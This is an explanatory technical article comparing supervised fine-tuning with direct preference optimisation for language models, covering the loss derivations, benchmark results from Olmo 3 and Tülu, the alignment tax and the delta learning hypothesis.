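# Direct preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning: gains in instruction following and losses in other abilities

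## How supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for turning a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. SFT trains the model to reproduce example answers. DPO trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. Developers commonly run SFT first and then DPO. People and automatic judges often like the model's answers more after DPO, but researchers have also found losses in other abilities.

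### The order of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but does not reliably respond to requests. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead of a story.

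Post-training covers every change developers make to the model's parameters after pretraining. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference optimisation, and sometimes a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a series of models called InstructGPT with a method that others later followed. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt for some 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the resulting SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement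 learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both stages used little computation compared with pretraining. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640.

DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single training run. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a typical recipe of one pass over the SFT data followed by one pass over the preference pairs. The second pass starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model, against which DPO measures change. The recipe skips the first pass when the starting model can already follow instructions.

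This order is customary, but developers can depart from it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning with no initial SFT, using rules that checked the accuracy and format of each answer. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### The supervised loss

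Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. SFT minimises the negative of that sum, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and example answers:

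$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t\le T}-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples in the dataset, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the example before position $t$. The loss is the same as in pretraining but applied to different data, and developers usually compute it only over the tokens of the answer, not the prompt. Since the probabilities at each position must sum to one, raising the probability of the example's token lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but the loss contains no information about which alternatives were bad.

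Loss on held-out examples is also an imperfect measure of what developers want. Ouyang and colleagues saw this loss begin to rise after one pass over the data, a sign that their SFT models were overfitting. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

### From RLHF to the DPO loss

RLHF begins with a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual one, supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of somebody preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

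$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In a preference dataset $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. After fitting a reward model to such choices, RLHF trains the language model to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

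The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model generates. It is zero when the trained and reference models give the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without a penalty, the model could shift towards answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring ones.

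Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this same objective and use the fact that it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and divided by $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. It is the best because the objective for a given prompt can be written as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

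The formula is little use for training directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, for the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ leaves the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which anyone can compute from the two language models. Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the DPO loss, in which $m_\theta$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards:

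$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Direct preference optimisation replaces the separate reward model with an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best model, and each family of such functions contains exactly one with the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

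DPO is equivalent to RLHF only at the optimum and under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but real training uses a limited set of pairs and stops short of any optimum. The DPO formula also has no separate KL penalty term, so *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the strength of an "implicit" penalty. The DPO loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on answers in the dataset, whereas RLHF applies its penalty to whatever the model currently writes.

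### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and we have one pair of answers. The table gives the natural logarithm of each whole answer's probability. These logarithms are large negative numbers because any particular long answer is improbable.

| | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −20 | −18 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected response | −22 | −25 | −3 | −0.3 |

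At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the margin between the implicit rewards is $0.2 - (-0.3) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The chosen response has become about seven times more likely and the rejected one about twenty times less likely. For the same change, the SFT loss on the chosen response would fall from 20 to 18, and the rejected response would not affect it.

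The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the same movement would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the model reach a given loss with less movement away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

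The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, makes the relation to SFT plainer:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term for $y_w$ is an ordinary SFT step on the chosen response, and the term for $y_l$ is an SFT step in reverse on the rejected one. The factor in front weights each pair. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at the end of the example, and close to zero once the chosen response has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one. It is above 0.5 when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

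### What each method can learn from its data

An SFT dataset contains only responses to imitate. These can include answers that the model would almost never have produced, and SFT trains it to reproduce the whole answer. But nothing in a demonstration marks which parts made it good and which were incidental. If a correct explanation includes a needless apology, SFT raises the probability of both.

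Direct preference optimisation trains a model on the difference between a chosen and a rejected response. If both responses begin with the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel exactly. If an apology appears only in rejected responses, the model becomes less likely to produce it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this less directly, however many apology-free demonstrations it uses. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. However, the model learns from every difference between the two, so if chosen responses tend to be longer, it also learns to write longer responses.

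Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic drew this contrast before DPO existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they described learning from preferences as learning "not just what to do but also what not to do". They found that training on ranked preferences clearly beat imitation when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but helped little when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails. The experiments measured how well models distinguished good answers from bad ones, so the result only suggests that the same pattern holds when models write answers.

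DPO is reward-based training in the broad sense, because it pushes the model towards answers that somebody ranked higher and its loss fits a reward function, with the language model itself serving as the reward model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) groups DPO with PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, because all three align the margins between a model's answers with recorded preferences. DPO is not reinforcement learning in the narrower sense, because the model does not generate new answers during training and receive scores for them. If it drifts towards a bad answer that is absent from the dataset, it therefore gets no feedback to correct it.

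### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters, in three settings. The first was an artificial task in which GPT-2-large, an older and smaller model, completed the openings of film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. Because the true reward was known, the team could plot it against KL divergence across 22 training runs. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier.

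The second setting was summarising Reddit posts with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best. Human raters compared summaries from several methods with the same PPO summaries, and chose DPO's in 58% of cases and the SFT model's in 43%. On that comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's in 47% of cases with one wording of its instructions and 54% with another, an early sign of how much a model judge's results can depend on its set-up.

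As a baseline in that experiment, the team fine-tuned the SFT model further on the chosen summaries alone, and it did not improve significantly. So on this task the gain came from the contrast between chosen and rejected summaries, not from seeing more good ones. This was partly because the chosen summaries came from a model much like the one in training, so the model had little to gain from copying them. Demonstrations from a stronger source might have worked better.

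The third setting was single-turn dialogue, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected. No SFT model existed for this setting, so the team made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 rated above the dataset's chosen responses. It roughly matched a method that needs far more computation because it generates 128 answers to each question and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

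These experiments measured performance on the trained tasks or closely related ones, such as summarising news articles after training on Reddit posts. They did not test knowledge, mathematics or code before and after DPO, so they do not show whether DPO affected those abilities. Rafailov and colleagues listed scaling to larger models and over-optimisation of the implicit reward as open questions, and noted a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training that might have been due to over-optimisation.

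### How researchers measure the results

"Instruction following" covers two abilities that need to be measured separately. Open-ended chat quality is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers a model's answers. Precise instruction following is how well a model meets constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately mark whether each answer met the constraints in the request. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 on both measures, but its performance still dropped when a request combined several constraints or fixed the number of sentences.

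The benchmarks below recur in the research on SFT and DPO. The last seven test other abilities, where any losses would appear.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended chat: how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a baseline model; a later version corrects for length |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended chat over several turns, with scores from a judge model |
| IFEval | Precise instruction following, with constraints that a program checks |
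| IFBench | The same ability on newer, less familiar constraints |
| MMLU | Knowledge, by multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic reasoning in school-level word problems |
| MATH | Competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions that must pass tests |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult |
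| DROP | Reading comprehension that calls for counting or arithmetic |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions |

A model can improve on one benchmark without improving on another. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which training on selected conversations raised a model's MT-Bench scores but left its MMLU scores almost unchanged.

### The alignment tax

A loss of other abilities after such training is usually called the alignment tax. The term is older than DPO. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In AI safety the term has a broader meaning, and LessWrong's *alignment tax* page includes extra developer time and computation as well as weaker performance. Research on fine-tuning mostly uses the term only for weaker performance.

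In early measurements from 2021, Askell and colleagues placed a long prompt of 14 example conversations before each task, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, rather than using RLHF. On Python coding, the prompt lowered small models' scores but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it slightly lowered scores at every size.

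The first well-known reports about RLHF came in 2022, and they disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO training lowered scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores stayed below GPT-3's. Raising $\beta$ worked less well, since it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP or SQuAD scores. This suggests that keeping a model closer to its reference preserves these abilities less well than continuing to train it on pretraining text.

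A second Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that whether RLHF raised or lowered scores depended on model size. Small models scored lower after RLHF, a loss the study called a "severe" tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised average scores on tasks posed without worked examples and left scores with examples about the same, with the trivia test TriviaQA as an exception. Bai, Jones and colleagues warned that extrapolating from studies of only small models could mislead.

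Both teams compared their RLHF models with the raw pretrained model. For a developer choosing between SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO, the relevant baseline is the SFT model, because SFT may already have caused part of any loss. By 2026 researchers were applying the term "alignment tax" to DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), for example, studies capability loss under a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length.

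## The case that preference optimisation adds what imitation cannot

Developers who add a preference stage argue that a model that has stopped improving from copying example answers can still improve by comparing better answers with worse ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has made the fullest case for this with its Olmo and Tülu models, whose training data and code it publishes. The earliest evidence came from outside the institute and concerned only chat.

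### Early evidence from chat models

In 2023 Lewis Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face released Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Mistral-7B on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers that GPT-4 had scored. Zephyr's MT-Bench score, out of ten, rose from 6.64 after SFT to 7.34 after DPO. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, repeated the recipe at NVIDIA and saw a rise from 6.77 to 7.60. Both gains are much larger than the difference of about 0.1 that the NVIDIA team regards as noise on this benchmark.

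The DPO stage also gave these models new data, and more SFT on UltraFeedback's better answers might have produced some of the same gain. Shen and colleagues partly addressed this objection in another experiment. They started again from Mistral-7B and applied the DPO loss without ranked answers, using the UltraChat demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own attempt at the same prompt as the rejected one. One pass over 50,000 conversations brought the model's score to 7.04, above both SFT models, although the only demonstrations it had seen came from the same collection. This is a single score from a judge model, but it suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses was itself useful.

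### The same answers under two losses

Researchers at the Allen Institute ran a more direct test while building Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). They took a 7B "Think" model that had finished SFT; Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. They then collected answers from the much stronger Qwen3-32B and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. One copy of the Think model got more SFT on the strong model's answers, while another was trained with DPO to prefer those same answers to the weak model's.

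| | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (chosen responses) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 64.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (rejected responses) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 27.2 | 55.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 76.1 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 40.2 | 72.6 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 75.5 |

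AIME is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. More SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. DPO's largest fall was in precise instruction following.

Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that their model got worse when it copied the stronger Qwen3-32B because it had already learned from better examples. Their SFT data for the final 7B model held about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mostly by two other strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. If they are right, Qwen3-32B's answers were worse than the examples the model had already imitated, but they were still far better than Qwen3-0.6B's, and DPO could use that difference. The experiment shows that imitating these answers had stopped helping, but better demonstrations, if available, might still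 have raised the scores.

Where imitation still helps, DPO's advantage can be much smaller. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems by writing formal logic programs that a solver checks. After SFT, they trained a 4B model further with either DPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation. On five hard benchmarks, DPO raised accuracy per attempt from 58.5% to 60.3%, and more SFT raised it to 59.1%. The share of problems solved on all four attempts rose from 40.9% to about 44% with either method.

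### Whether reinforcement learning makes the stage redundant

Many developers now finish training with RLVR, which also rewards good answers over bad ones. If RLVR could do everything DPO does, the preference stage would be unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the final 7B Think model by running 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT model and 1,000 from the DPO model.

| Stages | Average of ten tests |
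|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points when RLVR followed it, so most of its benefit remained. After RLVR, the models trained with and without DPO scored similarly on mathematics problems that RLVR targeted directly, but the DPO model kept its lead on tests that RLVR did not improve, such as AlpacaEval.

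These figures come from one run of each evaluation. About a third of the final 2.2-point difference comes from GPQA, where the score was 50.2 with DPO and 42.7 without. GPQA was also the least stable test in the suite, but the 7.5-point gap is large compared with its standard deviation of about 1.5 points between repeated runs. Seven of the other nine tests also favoured the DPO start, six of them by at least 1.5 points and the seventh by at least half a point. The other two favoured the SFT start by half a point or less.

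### Gains and losses by stage

The Instruct versions of Olmo 3, which answer without long reasoning, changed much more under DPO than the Think versions did. The table gives some of the Instruct versions' scores after each training stage. The last column for each size includes RLVR.

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
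| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

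Supporters of the stage emphasise that the gains in this table extend well beyond chat. AlpacaEval scores rose by more than 20 points at both sizes, and scores for mathematics, science questions and general reasoning also improved. The losses were small by comparison. At 7B, LiveCodeBench fell from 20.0 to 18.8, and MBPP+, a test of short Python programs, fell from 56.5 to 55.9. At 32B, DPO improved both coding scores but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. RLVR more than made up the 7B coding losses but recovered little of the 32B safety loss, and it lowered the 32B model's AlpacaEval score by almost ten points.

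The Think models started from higher scores and gained less. At 32B, DPO raised LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9 and AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7, while MMLU barely changed. At 7B, MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4.

A comparison between stages cannot separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of new data. Many of the chosen responses for the Instruct models came from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. In that mode it scores 84.3 on MATH, so SFT on those answers might also have improved the models' mathematics. Longer answers may also account for part of the gain. Ettinger and colleagues note that MATH and AIME scores increase with response length, and that larger models tend to write longer answers. They therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens, accepting lower mathematics scores after DPO in exchange for a more concise model. The concise model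 also performed better after RLVR.

### Why the gap between answers matters

The Olmo team updated an older recipe for the Instruct models' preference data, using better models to write the answers and a newer version of GPT-4 to judge them. A 7B model trained on the new data averaged 55.4, no better than the 55.5 it reached with the old data. The team concluded that the answers had become too uniformly good, leaving little difference between chosen and rejected responses. When they added weak models to the pool and always used the worst answer as the rejected response, the average rose to 57.4.

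Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Olmo 3, had already proposed an explanation in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") even when it can already write a better answer than either. SFT on the better answer would then hurt or do nothing, but preference optimisation would still help, because the model can learn from the pair what makes one answer better than the other and improve in the same direction beyond the better answer.

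In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues counted an answer as better the more bold section headings it had. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that averages 5.9 such headings per answer, and trained copies of it on answers with very few headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
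| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into one. The two control conditions show that the direction of the preference caused this, since reversing the preference had the opposite effect and removing it had almost no effect. The experiment also shows a danger, because the preference pairs set no limit on the number of headings.

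The same contrast appeared with real answers. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. In another test, they paired the 8B model's own answers with those of the 3B model. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average by 0.4 points, although those answers were no better than what it could already produce. Training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the average by 0.7 points.

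### Matching an expensive recipe with small models

These gains were modest, and the hypothesis would matter more to developers if training based on it could produce a competitive model. Geng and colleagues used the Allen Institute's 2024 Tülu 3 recipe as a comparison. Its answers came from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and the same starting point, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in its family. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge.

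| Model | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| + DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| + DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| + DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| + DPO, original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Its chosen responses came from a model that averages 57.5 on these tests, almost the same as the model being trained, and its rejected responses came from a model that averages 45.8.

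An average can hide differences in particular skills. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, scores 63.1 on MATH, twice as high as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so Tülu's gain on MATH is poor evidence that it learned to do better than those responses. The Llama pair provides better evidence on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7, just below Tülu's 76.0, yet training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of the 1B model raised Tülu's score to 81.5.

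Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less, and raising it added little once the model that wrote them was about as capable as the model being trained. SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with the 3B model's. But the model being trained, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been trained on answers from humans and GPT-4o, which probably left SFT with less to add.

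### A proof in a simpler setting

Geng and colleagues also proved that two poor teachers can improve a better student in logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each classifier is a vector $\theta$ that assigns an input $x$ to class 1 with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between its vector and that of a perfect classifier, $\theta^*$. The student has cosine $\alpha_0$. For every input, a teacher with cosine $\alpha_c$ supplies the chosen label $y_c$, and a worse teacher with cosine $\alpha_r$ supplies the rejected label $y_r$.

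Training raises the log probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $(y - \sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$, so when we subtract one gradient from the other, the student's own prediction cancels and leaves $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, this points in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}, \qquad \langle v, \theta^*\rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

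The update therefore has a component towards the perfect classifier whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, however bad both may be. It also carries some of the teachers' mistakes. The student improves, for a suitable length of training, if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the teachers' mistakes push the student further into its own. Take a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, which is about 80% accurate, and teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, which are about 67% and 60% accurate. The useful term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $s$ is close to zero.

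This explanation is an analogy, since a language model is not a linear classifier. The proof is also less reassuring when the teachers and the student make related mistakes, as language models trained on much the same web text may do. But training for too long does let the teachers' errors accumulate, as the proof implies. In Olmo 3, AlpacaEval and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the amount of preference data instead of using all they had.

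### Where weak pairs fail

A quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not always help. Geng and colleagues found that Tülu got worse when trained to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, making the rejected one less likely also suppresses good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a loss when both answers came from models weaker than the student. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of its 3B sibling lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts.

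Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, raise a more general objection. If all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, the student can learn to tell the two authors apart by their habits. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. Somebody who looked only at bullet points could then identify the chosen response with accuracy

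$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If a habit appears in 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, picking the response that has the habit, and guessing when both or neither do, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time without any attention to quality. More pairs from the same two models do not reduce this bias, but answers from many models do, because the same habit then appears among both chosen and rejected responses.

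Curci and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small earlier model from the Allen Institute. Training on its original preference data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised its average over four tests by 4.80 points. When they replaced those answers with answers from a single pair of models, the average fell by 0.14 points across the pairs they tried. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a single pair than with the original data.

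This conflicts with the Tülu result, and with a similar experiment in which Geng and colleagues raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0 using one pair of Qwen models. The difference may come from the size of the student, the choice of pair or the training settings, but no experiment has yet separated these. The objection is to a shortcut for making preference data, not to the preference stage itself. DPO with varied data improved the average score of every model Curci and colleagues trained. Variety had also helped the Olmo team, whose 7B Instruct model averaged 57.6 with pairs from two fixed models and 60.4 after they added pairs that GPT had judged, although about two-thirds of that improvement came from BIG-Bench Hard.

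Experiments on a reasoning model make it less clear what the pairs teach. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's reasoning model Nemotron-8B. SFT on solutions from a weak 7B model made it worse at mathematics, but DPO that preferred those solutions to a 3B model's helped about as much as DPO on verified answers from the far stronger DeepSeek R1. This result supports delta learning. The researchers then varied which solutions were correct. Mathematics scores rose from a baseline of about 71.1% to 73.0% when the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong, but they also rose when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. The scores for all four combinations were within 1.1 points of each other.

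Lee and colleagues infer that the model learned mainly from the quality of the reasoning and only partly from the final answers. That fits their finding that pairs were especially useful when the two solutions differed greatly in how well each step followed from the last. But a simpler possible explanation for some of the gain is that DPO training on mathematics solutions helps regardless of which solution is labelled "chosen". In the experiments with headings and with the Llama models, by contrast, reversing the labels removed the gain.

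### Why some supervised fine-tuning must come first

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested whether developers could skip demonstrations and train on comparisons alone. They divided a fixed number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, between SFT and preference optimisation, mostly DPO. SFT received all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples. They trained more than 1,000 models across four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

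SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but beyond that the best results came from making preference pairs a growing share of the data. Using 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as using 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT on every task except instruction following. Preference data can also be cheaper. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each GPT-4o demonstration and $0.0011 for each GPT-4o preference label. In published estimates for human work, demonstrations cost between one and two times as much as preferences.

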